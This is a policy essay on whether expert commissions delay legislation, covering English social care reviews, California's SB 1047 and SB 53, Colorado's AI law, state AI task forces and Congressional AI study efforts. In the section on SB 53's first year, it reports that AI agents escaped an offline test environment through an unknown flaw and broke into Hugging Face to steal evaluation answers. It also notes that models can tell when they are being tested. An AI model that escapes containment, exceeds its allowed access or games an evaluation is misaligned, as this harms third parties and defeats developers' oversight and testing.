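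The research deserves only part of the credit for this. Economists and environmental campaigners developed the case for permit trading largely outside the programme. The programme's ten years of study also concentrated on lakes, forests and buildings, and gave little attention to the strongest argument for acting, which was the deaths caused by fine particles in the air. Economists later found that preventing those deaths accounted for most of the law's measurable benefit. Congress kept the programme going after 1990 to track the effects of the emission cuts, which could be studied only once a rule was in force.

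### Social care in England: a law that ministers never switched on

English councils pay for personal care, such as help with washing and dressing, only for people with limited savings. Others pay for themselves, and a long illness can cost them more than £100,000. In December 1997 Tony Blair's government appointed a royal commission on the problem, chaired by the philosopher Stewart Sutherland. In March 1999 a majority of the commission recommended free, tax-funded personal care for everyone who needed it. Two members dissented over the cost.

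Ministers rejected free personal care for older people in England in July 2000. Scotland's new devolved government adopted the proposal, and the care began there in July 2002. Both governments had the same report, so the evidence in it cannot explain their different decisions. Only the Scottish government was willing to pay for the care.

The next major review did lead to a law. The economist Andrew Dilnot began work in July 2010 and reported a year later, proposing a lifetime cap of about £35,000 on what anyone pays for care. Parliament passed the Care Act in May 2014, and ministers intended to set the cap at £72,000 for older people from April 2016. But the act left the start date to ministers. In 2015 they postponed the cap to 2020, and they later dropped that plan. Boris Johnson's government announced a cap of £86,000 for October 2023, a later government moved it to October 2025, and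 Labour ministers cancelled it in July 2024 before it had taken effect.

The base-closure law gave the Defense Department two years to start each closure and six to finish. The Care Act, which followed the Dilnot review, had no such deadline, so even after Parliament had voted, the old system stayed in place if the government did nothing. The Act's passage alone therefore does not show that the review succeeded.

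Ministers also had financial and political reasons to hesitate. A cap on care costs requires money immediately and mostly helps people who have assets, and the parties have never agreed on how much of the cost taxpayers should cover. In the 2017 election campaign, Theresa May proposed that more people should pay for care from the value of their homes, and had to change the plan within days. Parliament might have rejected a commission's plan in an all-or-nothing vote. The reviews neither caused nor resolved this disagreement.

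Labour announced another social care commission in January 2025, led by Louise Casey, a former senior official, to work in two phases and finish in 2028. Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, sped it up in July 2026 (Civil Service World, *Burnham brings forward social care review*, 2026). The revised terms of reference merge the phases and set a final date of summer 2027 (Department of Health and Social Care, *Independent Commission on Adult Social Care*, 2025). In *Governance in social care* (2026), a study written for the commission, Curry, Oung and colleagues note that politicians have failed to achieve reform for three decades and that no single body oversees the system.

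Casey has made some recommendations before the commission ends. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Letter to Baroness Casey* (2026) describes ministers' progress on these by June 2026. In November Casey told the Covid-19 inquiry that the government could act on its social care recommendations immediately, according to the Casey Commission's *Baroness Casey* (2026), which also accuses successive governments of being "asleep at the wheel". Early proposals let ministers make smaller changes while the argument over funding continues.

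The government will still have no legal duty to bring in a bill after the main report, but the new date improves the chances that the report leads to a law. Britain must hold a general election by August 2029, so a report in summer 2027 leaves about two years to pass a law and start applying it, compared with little more than one under the original date.

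## The working groups behind California's and Colorado's AI laws

Nothing required California to act on the work of Governor Newsom's working group on frontier AI, yet the state enacted a frontier AI law exactly a year after the veto that prompted the group. Colorado passed its law first, then set up two study commissions to revise it, and replaced it before it took effect. People who think commissions build agreement can cite both cases, and so can people who think commissions delay and weaken laws.

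### California, from veto to law

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 passed the California legislature in late August 2024. OpenAI's leaders opposed it, and eight members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his veto message, which appears in a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (September 2025), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be as dangerous. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems.

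Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, for that analysis. Legislators could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but they had not overridden any veto in more than 40 years.

Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025. The first version only protected whistleblowers at AI companies and set out plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. The Senate passed that version 37 to 0. The vote is weak evidence of agreement on safety rules, because the bill did not yet include the rules that would replace those in SB 1047.

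In July 2025, after the working group's March draft and June final report, Wiener added requirements for published safety plans, reports on new models and incident reports to SB 53. An Assembly committee then strengthened the bill, but legislators cut it back in early September. The Assembly passed it by 45 votes to 7 on 12 September, according to a floor analysis from the California Legislature, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

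### The two bills, duty by duty

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) and *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) both applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. SB 1047 covered only those that also cost more than $100 million to train. SB 53 reserves most of its duties, which began in January 2026, for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| Duty | SB 1047 | Would have begun | SB 53 |
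|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test each model before release, and withhold it if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | January 2025 | Explain how the company assesses catastrophic risk, and follow its own plan |
| Transparency | Publish a safety protocol, with redactions | January 2025 | Publish a safety framework, and a report with each new model |
| Shutdown | Keep the ability to shut a model down completely | January 2025 | None |
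| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | January 2025 | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Audits | Hire an independent auditor every year | January 2026 | None |
| Liability | Damages, plus penalties for harm of up to 10 percent of the model's computing cost, or 30 percent for repeat violations | January 2026 for the penalties | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
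| Oversight | A nine-member Board of Frontier Models | January 2026 | Yearly advice from the Department of Technology on whom the law should cover |

SB 1047 set 2026 start dates only for audits, the board and the penalties for harm. It set no date for its other duties, so under California's usual rule they would have begun on 1 January 2025.

SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so its maximum penalty for a first violation that caused harm would have been at least $10 million, ten times SB 53's limit. SB 53 also creates no new liability for harms that AI systems cause, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener.

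SB 53 goes further than SB 1047 in one respect, the disclosure of risks. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a model, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to send a similar statement only to the attorney general.

### How much delay the group added

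For the duties that both bills contain in some form, such as published safety plans and incident reports, the veto cost a year:

added delay = 1 January 2026 − 1 January 2025 = 12 months

California has not enacted mandatory testing or shutdown, so there is no later date to compare with SB 1047's. It has not required audits either, but Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). SB 1047 would have covered largely the same companies, so their first compulsory audits will come two years later than under that bill. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 "would have sped up state AI policy by about two years". That estimate matches the delay for audits but is longer than the delay for safety plans.

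These figures measure the effect of the veto, not of the working group. If Newsom had not convened the group, Wiener would still have needed a new bill, which could have passed in 2025 and would normally have taken effect on 1 January 2026, the same day as SB 53. Wiener seems to have held back the safety duties until the experts reported, but they reported in time for the 2025 session, so the wait did not delay the law.

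The group therefore added a year only if Newsom would have signed SB 1047 without a study to point to. That seems doubtful, because he already had other expert studies to cite. His veto message also mentioned risk analyses by state agencies and work at the federal AI Safety Institute. It is at least as likely that he would have vetoed a second safety bill that had no expert report behind it, in which case the group made the law come sooner.

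### What the working group recommended

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) took no position on any bill but offered eight principles under the motto "trust but verify", which meant relying on companies' expertise while giving outsiders ways to check their claims. They wrote that developers should publish more about their safety practices and pre-release testing. The state should protect whistleblowers, and outside researchers should be able to evaluate models without fear of legal action. Developers should have to report harmful incidents, and users should be able to report them too. Legislators should be able to revise the thresholds that decide which companies a law covers.

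The group drew these principles partly from older industries. Tobacco companies suppressed research on the harms of their products, and oil companies had their own evidence about climate change, so the group concluded that the public cannot rely on companies alone to disclose risks. The group also saw a reason to act before a technology settles in the early internet, where the first design choices proved long-lasting.

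Bommasani and colleagues argued that regulators need not wait for harm to occur, since nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would do. But they described the evidence on the most serious AI risks as inconclusive, and noted that some experts thought those risks were decades away while others expected large-scale harm within months. They therefore favoured rules that would produce more evidence, which helps explain why SB 53 concentrates on disclosure.

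They also listed what had changed in the months since the veto. Developers had learned to improve models by giving them more computing power to reason through problems while in use. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had become much more capable. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a test. Anthropic had added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. Some models could also often tell when researchers were testing them, so tests might understate the danger. Evidence of risks from weapons and loss of control had grown in the three months between the draft and the final report.

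Newsom had asked for an analysis of where AI was heading, and the working group found that the risks were growing. Yet the next bill was less strict than SB 1047, which suggests that a lack of evidence had not been the main obstacle to the earlier bill. The group's preference for disclosure explains part of the difference, but some of its recommendations were also dropped.

### Who weakened the bill

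The Assembly committee's September analysis calls SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". It looks like the weaker law that a gatekeeper, here Newsom, offers a majority in the worked example. But the version that passed the Senate was weaker still, and the report gave Wiener grounds for adding to it, so the bill's history does not show experts watering down a strong bill.

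In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed yearly third-party audits to carry out the group's advice on outside assessment. The audits would not begin until 2030, so that enough auditors could set up in business. By September, legislators had removed the audits from the bill, which the committee said they had narrowed "to address opposition concerns". The group's report had not changed in the meantime, so it cannot be the reason for the removal.

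Other recommendations met a similar fate in September:

- The group wanted whistleblower protection, and legislators removed contractors from it.
- The group wanted thresholds that could keep up with the technology. Legislators took away the attorney general's power to adjust the law's coverage and left the Department of Technology to give advice.
- The group wanted incident reports, and legislators limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that had already caused harm.

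They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill. The state chamber of commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless it was amended. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (San Francisco Public Press, 2025), Winshell attributed the weakening of the bill to technology industry lobbying. Winshell's later article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), criticised the cuts to whistleblower protection. The final law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another role who discovers a danger may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

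Newsom also helped shape the final text. When he signed the bill, Wiener thanked the administration for "working with us to refine the legislation", according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). Outsiders cannot tell which cuts the governor asked for and which the companies won directly. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

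Defenders can point out that SB 53 became law and SB 1047 did not. Anthropic supported SB 53, the three leaders of the working group welcomed it, and New York and Illinois passed similar laws. But Tama has in mind deadlocks in which reformers cannot agree on a plan, and a majority of California's legislators had already agreed on SB 1047. Only Governor Newsom still had to be persuaded, and he would have found it awkward to veto a bill based on an expert report he had requested. In return, the bill could include only what he would sign.

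### SB 53 in its first year

The first alleged violation came within weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law in releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied it, Fortune (2026) reported. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, thought the case embarrassing because SB 53 asks companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The attorney general's office told Fortune only that it was committed to enforcing state law. That month Attorney General Rob Bonta was hiring AI specialists for a new oversight programme, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

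A much harder test came in the summer. OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, and had confined them to a computing environment without internet access. The agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to steal the answers to the evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July 2026, and five days later OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible. Around 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local.

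SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to tell the state about the attack. Arnold and Llerena reviewed the law's four kinds of critical safety incident in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and only if the incident shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought this last condition was the hardest to meet. They also argued that officials would often need the information in a report to know whether the law required one. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold".

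The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have come closer to covering it. A loss of control counted if it damaged "rights in money or property", and deception counted without proof of greater catastrophic risk. The September cuts removed both provisions. Companies that wanted a narrower bill therefore won an exemption that mattered within a year, and New York and Illinois copied the narrower definition.

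Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. Its definition of an incident included a critical failure of technical controls and a model acting without a user's request, and it did not require deception. But the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, and OpenAI could have disputed that, much as it could under SB 53. SB 1047 would more clearly have changed who could investigate, because it required yearly audits. The researchers who examined this attack did so because OpenAI let them. The company restricted them to 18 days in June and July, although it had detected irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked.

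Reactions to the attack have mostly favoured a stricter law. Bonta announced an investigation. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Newsom's office replied to critics that legislators had designed SB 53 "to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Two members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they did not regret doing so, and Khanna still preferred federal regulation.

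It is otherwise hard to tell how well the law works. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Incident reports are confidential, and the state's first annual summary of them is not due until 2027. The Department of Technology must advise legislators by 1 January 2027 on whether to change the definitions that decide whom the law covers.

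The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others calls SB 53 a "critical first step" and urges California to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Cuéllar and Singer worked on both that report and the 2025 one, so they were partly judging their own design. They defend SB 53 as a source of evidence for stronger rules, but in the Hugging Face case the public learned what happened from the victim, OpenAI's voluntary disclosure and researchers OpenAI had given access.

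### Colorado: two groups and a law that never took effect

Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, instead concerned automated decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical treatment. Companies that built or used AI systems for such decisions had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Companies that used the systems also had to assess their effects regularly, tell people about them and offer a way to appeal. The law set no safety duties for frontier models as such. Colorado's experience is therefore evidence about how commissions affect AI laws, but not about safeguards against catastrophic risk.

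Polis signed the bill with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. The legislature set up a task force, which reported in February 2025. Its members agreed on some changes but remained firmly divided over others. A bill to amend the law failed that spring. Legislators tried again in a special session in August, could not agree on new terms, and settled for moving the start date to 30 June 2026.

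In October 2025 Polis convened a working group, which proposed a replacement law in March 2026. In April a court put the old law on hold. The legislature adopted the group's proposal almost word for word as SB 26-189, and Polis signed it on 14 May. It takes effect in 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and the required impact assessments. It relies mainly on telling people when a system has helped make a decision about them, and on letting them correct errors and ask for a human review.

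The old law was originally due to take effect on 1 February 2026, so Coloradans will wait at least eleven months longer for any protection of this kind. The August postponement accounts for five of those months, and the new law for the rest. The duty of care will not take effect at all.

### Agreement or dilution in Colorado

Colorado fits Tama's theory better than California does. It had a real deadlock: two attempts to rewrite the law failed in 2025, and a task force could not settle the main disputes. Legislators then passed the second group's text with hardly any changes, as one would expect if it served as a focal point.

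The two groups faced different pressures, though. When the task force reported, the law was still a year from taking effect, and everyone could hold out. When the working group reported, companies had a little over three months left to comply. Doing nothing would have brought the stricter law into force, whereas in California it meant having no law. The approaching deadline gave businesses a strong reason to seek a deal. It should have given the law's supporters an equally strong reason to refuse one, yet they accepted much weaker duties.

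One explanation is that the old law's start date no longer seemed certain. Legislators had already moved it once, and industry groups had been lobbying for changes since 2024. President Donald Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws also singled out Colorado's. Supporters may have preferred a weak law to another postponement or a defeat in court. The April stay came after the working group published its proposal, so it cannot explain what the group recommended. But it could explain why legislators changed so little of the proposal, because the alternative was a law the state might not be able to enforce.

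On the less favourable reading, the study groups gave opponents the time they needed. If legislators had kept the original date, companies would have been complying from February 2026, and repeal would have taken away protections that people were already using. Instead, each round of study gave legislators another reason to treat the law as provisional. But the first task force did not change the start date. Legislators moved it in August 2025, six months after the task force had finished, because they could not agree.

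If the old law would have taken effect on 30 June 2026 without the working group, the group's proposal delayed regulation by at least six months and removed the strongest duties. If the courts would have kept the law on hold into 2027, or legislators would have postponed it again, the group caused little or no delay and may have secured some protections that Colorado would otherwise have lacked. The second possibility looks more likely after the April stay than it did when the group began work in October, so the estimate depends partly on a court order the group could not have foreseen.

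## AI commissions in other states and in Congress

The Kansas Health Institute (2026), a research organisation, compared 16 bills from 12 states and Guam that would create or revise an AI task force, council or commission. By 13 February 2026, four had become law, six had failed and six were pending.

Those figures understate how often the proposals succeed. Mississippi's House bill counts as a failure because it died in the Senate, but six days later the governor signed a nearly identical Senate bill. Virginia's senators merged their bill into another that became law in April 2024. If each proposal counts once, legislators had settled nine and passed five of them.

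| Place | Status | Members | When the body must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | Pending | 7, all legislators | By 31 January 2026 |
| Guam | Enacted | 11 voting members from government and business | Draft framework a year after the first meeting, final one 6 to 8 months later |
| Hawaii | Pending | 24, mostly agency heads | Final report by the end of 2027 |
| Maryland | Enacted | Legislators, officials and people from business, universities and nonprofits | Every July from 2026 |
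| Mississippi | Enacted | 7 voting members, 5 of them officials | Every December until the end of 2027 |
| Texas | Failed | 7 | By December 2026 |
| Virginia | Enacted through another bill | 20, including 13 private citizens | Every year |
| West Virginia | Enacted | Mostly agency heads and the governor's appointees | Every July until 2027 |

Fifteen of the 16 bodies could only advise, and the entry for the other, proposed in a failed Connecticut bill, lists no powers. No entry describes a required vote after the report. Alaska's resolution was still pending in mid-February 2026, although its task force was due to have reported and dissolved by then.

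The bodies also differ in what they produce. Guam's must deliver a regulatory framework, and Mississippi's may draft changes to state law. Most of the others need only submit findings and recommendations, so someone else has to write any bill. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's experience suggests that ready-made drafts help.

The 16 bodies concentrate on jobs, schools, privacy, discrimination and state agencies' use of AI, and none lists the safety of the most capable models among its subjects. Mississippi's task force comes closest, because its duties include developing frameworks for testing AI. Such bodies could delay frontier AI safeguards only if legislators treated AI as one subject and postponed every AI bill until the report arrived.

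### What the states did in the meantime

Maryland fits the critics' account best. In 2025 its legislators considered but did not pass SB 936, which would have imposed duties on companies that develop or use AI for high-stakes decisions, much as Colorado's first law did. In the same session legislators created a workgroup whose subjects include regulating AI in decisions that affect people's livelihoods. Its first report was due in July 2026, after that year's session, so any bill based on it has to wait until January 2027. The dates alone don't show whether the workgroup displaced SB 936 or was a consolation for supporters who had already lost.

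Virginia's commission did not delay a similar bill. Legislators set up the commission in 2024 and passed the bill, which covered high-risk AI, in February 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it that March. In Texas, a bill to create an advisory council to study AI died in 2025, but legislators passed a broader law in the same session, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act.

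Washington State created an AI task force under its attorney general in 2024. The final report was due on 1 July 2026, more than three months after legislators had finished for the year. Their next regular session starts in January 2027, so the reporting date added about six months in which no bill could pass. Legislators still acted on some AI issues before the report was due. In 2025 they made it a crime to distribute forged digital likenesses of real people in order to harm or defraud someone.

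Wisconsin's study committee on AI regulation made seven recommendations in February 2025, and the state has no frontier AI law. Governor Tony Evers signed a law on AI in political advertising in March 2024, before the committee started work, and one against sexual deepfakes in October 2025. Alabama set up a commission in 2026 with a single subject, children's safety. Based on Tama's evidence, this narrow mandate should make it easier for members to agree.

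Two of the states with frontier AI laws, New York and Illinois, passed them without waiting for proposed studies. New York legislators have repeatedly introduced a bill to create a temporary commission on how to regulate AI. Illinois has had a task force on generative AI (systems that produce text or images) since 2023, and a pending bill would require it to file a further report by the end of 2026.

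In these states, narrow laws, especially against deepfakes, passed while a commission was at work. Broad duties on companies were harder to pass, and Virginia's veto shows that a governor can block them without a commission's involvement. The laws that passed are only weak evidence that commissions don't delay regulation, because states whose legislators care more about AI probably create more task forces and also pass more laws. A commission could delay some bills in such a state, and the state could still pass more AI laws than others.

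### Congress studies AI, 2018 to 2024

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in August 2018 as part of the annual defence act. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the 15-member commission. It published its final report in March 2021 and closed that October.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence sent Congress recommendations every quarter during 2020, and the defence act that became law on 1 January 2021 adopted several of them, two months before the commission's final report. One had the Pentagon's AI centre report directly to the department's leadership. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 then funded chip factories in the United States and gave the National Science Foundation a technology directorate, both close to what the commission had urged. The commission was only partly responsible for these measures,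 since a worldwide chip shortage and heavy lobbying by industry also pushed Congress towards them. Congress did not create the academy for digital civil servants that the commission wanted or raise civilian spending on AI research to the proposed $32 billion a year.

The proposals Congress adopted spent money or reorganised agencies. None imposed safety duties on AI developers, but the commission did not delay such duties, because hardly anyone in Congress was trying to pass them at the time.

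In June 2023, Representatives Ted Lieu, Ken Buck and Anna Eshoo introduced the National AI Commission Act, which would have created a 20-member commission, half chosen by each party, to recommend how the government should regulate AI. An interim report would have been due after six months and a final report six months later. Congress never voted on the bill. If it had passed the bill by the end of 2023 and everyone had met the deadlines, the final report would have been ready by about the end of 2024. Two years later, Congress still has not passed a comprehensive AI law, so going without the commission did not produce one sooner.

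Instead, each chamber studied AI in its own way. Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, organised nine closed "AI Insight Forums" in the autumn of 2023, where senators heard from technology executives, researchers and advocacy groups. The report that followed in May 2024 recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on civilian AI research, the same figure the national security commission had proposed. It left the Senate's committees to write any rules.

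Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argue in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that closed-door hearings were partly why bills on election deepfakes, high-risk AI and personal data stalled despite support from both parties. Without public hearings, they argue, neither the press nor the public understood the need to act. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations.

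The secrecy cannot fully explain the outcome, because Senate committees also held public hearings on AI in those years and approved bills that never reached a floor vote. The lack of time may have done as much harm. Schumer announced the effort in June 2023, and the report took 11 months. That left less than eight months, including an election, before the Congress ended and every pending bill died.

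The House acted later still. In February 2024, Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, appointed a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, chaired it, with Lieu as co-chair. Its report of 17 December 2024 made 89 recommendations and favoured regulating AI step by step, sector by sector. That Congress ended about two weeks later, so any bill based on the report would have to start again in the next one.

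The task force may still have made it easier to write bills later, since its members spent ten months working through the subject together. Obernolte and Lieu are now among the main sponsors of AI safety bills in the House, each with a partner from the other party, though they might have sponsored such bills anyway.

In May 2025, early in the next Congress, the House voted to bar states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision in July by 99 votes to 1. That spring Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which requires websites to remove intimate images posted without consent, including those made with AI. No commission had proposed the law. It had nearly unanimous support in Congress and passed the House by 409 votes to 2.

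### A stall without a commission

The main federal bill on frontier AI also came from ordinary legislative work. In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

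Obernolte introduced a fuller version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, with Trahan as a cosponsor. Its requirements increase with the developer's size and include risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). California's legislators cut audits from SB 53, so the federal bill is stricter on audits than the state law it might displace.

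House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none had reached the floor by 17 September. One of the bills would have required developers of advanced AI to be transparent, report incidents and undergo outside audits.

By then the AI companies themselves were asking for rules. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the industry must slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day. *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that senators from both parties predicted Congress would not act. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

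The House was about to begin a recess lasting until early November. A group of Democrats asked Johnson to postpone it until members had passed AI safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026). Johnson said, in response to the wider demand for rules, that the companies could regulate themselves. President Donald Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax". In the Senate, Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed their leaders for a vote on a testing bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican, said he did not see a solution ready for a vote.

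Nobody in this account used a study commission to delay a decision. Johnson and Trump opposed new rules openly, as the gatekeeper model predicts when open refusal does a politician little harm. The Republican leaders controlled the floor and blocked the bills by not bringing them to a vote.

Members of Congress who did want rules disagreed about which agency should apply them. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Trahan wanted the Commerce Department, not the national security agencies, to oversee AI safety in public view. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill assigned testing to the Energy Department. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would have let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down.

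Ted Cruz, the chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, was working on a bill with the majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was not part of those talks and opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard.

Congress therefore had both of the problems at issue between critics and defenders of commissions. Reformers were split between several plans, and a respected panel might have led them to settle on one. But the Speaker and the president did not want any of them, so agreement among reformers would not by itself have brought a plan to a vote.

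On 4 October, less than three weeks after the "hoax" remark, President Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. Congress does not have to act on its advice.

### Baird's six-month commission

Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the commerce secretary, made the fullest recent case for a new commission in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026). She wrote that Congress was unprepared to regulate AI and far from agreement with the president about the government's role. She proposed a commission of congressional committee leaders, former officials, independent experts and people from the private sector, including AI developers. It would issue an initial report within six months.

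The commission would work out what the federal government needs to be able to do, starting from the Commerce Department's centre for evaluating AI, which has no regulatory power. It would set out the responsibilities of developers and of the companies that deploy their models, and how to enforce those responsibilities. It would also design a system for companies, agencies and allies to share information about risks, and identify the most urgent international agreements, including with China.

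Baird wants Congress to act before the commission has answers. She would require independent reviewers inside AI companies and government safety reviews "right away". These interim measures separate her plan from the kind of commission that critics object to, because some rules would apply while the panel worked. But making companies comply would probably require a new law, which would need many of the same votes that the existing bills lacked. If Congress created the commission but left out the immediate steps, which are more contentious, Baird's plan would become an ordinary study.

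Her precedents are less encouraging than she suggests. She cites the Aspin-Brown Commission, which proposed refocusing the intelligence agencies after the Cold War on threats such as terrorism. That commission took nearly a year and a half to report, and the overhaul of the agencies came only after the attacks of September 2001. The 9/11 Commission's report led to a law within months, but the report itself took 20 months to produce.

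A private panel did produce a plan in six months. The Markle Foundation, which Baird then led, convened it in April 2002 and needed no statute or appointments by congressional leaders to do so. The plan called for intelligence agencies to share information much more widely, and Baird writes that agencies began to act on it while the 9/11 Commission was still working.

Suppose the new Congress passed a law creating Baird's commission by the end of January 2027. If setting it up took the six months that the Congressional Research Service warns of, and the study period started at the first meeting, the report would arrive around the end of January 2028, at the start of a presidential election year. If the study period started when the bill became law, the report would be due in July 2027, but the commission might have almost no time to write it. Congress could shorten the wait by naming the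 members in the law itself or having its leaders choose them before the vote.

On 23 October 2026, Baird wrote that she wanted Congress to begin at once so that its new members would be ready to act by spring. By early December, that timetable was already slipping.

The committee leaders she would put on the panel could help move a bill, as the Solarium Commission's four sitting members of Congress did. But Tama partly blames sitting members for the 2010 fiscal commission's failure to agree.

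Hickok and Rotenberg's complaint about the Senate forums also bears on Baird's plan. Baird wants a "thoughtful space" where members can learn from one another, and Tama's evidence suggests that private discussion helps commissioners agree. Hickok and Rotenberg want Congress to do its AI work in public, and they point out that even the 9/11 Commission held open hearings. That commission also deliberated in private, so an AI commission could do both, and publish what companies told it.

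Thomas Massie, a departing Republican representative from Kentucky, has a more basic objection to letting the industry help write rules. In Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), he argues that technology executives write the laws that govern them and fund the politicians who pass them. He was answering a post by Amodei, not Baird's plan, but that plan would give AI developers seats.

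### New committees in the next Congress

Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. Hickok and Rotenberg cite an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That figure combines worries about AI with opposition to data centres, so it is weak evidence of support for safety rules in particular. But it makes an open refusal to act look politically riskier than in September.

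Most of the new proposals are for committees of sitting members, not outside commissions. In September, Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a select committee on AI (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked the two candidates for majority leader, Schumer and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, to consider one too. In his letter, which his office published on 19 November (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026), he wrote that the committee would work alongside the existing ones and keep a "constant spotlight" on AI. He therefore expects the committee to hold public attention, contrary to the claim that such bodies let an issue be forgotten. He also told the candidates that the next leader should have a plan for regulation on the first day.

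Van Hollen responded with a plan to create a joint committee of both chambers, move existing bipartisan bills and use the current committees for oversight (Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle*, 2026). Those bills would require independent evaluation of leading AI companies and make developers liable for the risks they create. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wants a single select committee to speed up technology bills. He also wants safety tests before release and a ban on AI that trains itself (The Phoenix Focal, *Gallego Calls for Ban on Self-Learning AI, Pre-Release Safety Tests*, 2026).

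Whether a new committee would save time depends on the powers the Senate gives it. If it took over AI bills from Commerce and the other committees, sponsors would have fewer chairs to satisfy. If those committees kept their jurisdiction, a bill might have to get through one more committee. A select committee that could only hold hearings would be a study commission made up of senators, and its members would have the same reasons as other commissioners to ask colleagues to wait for its findings.

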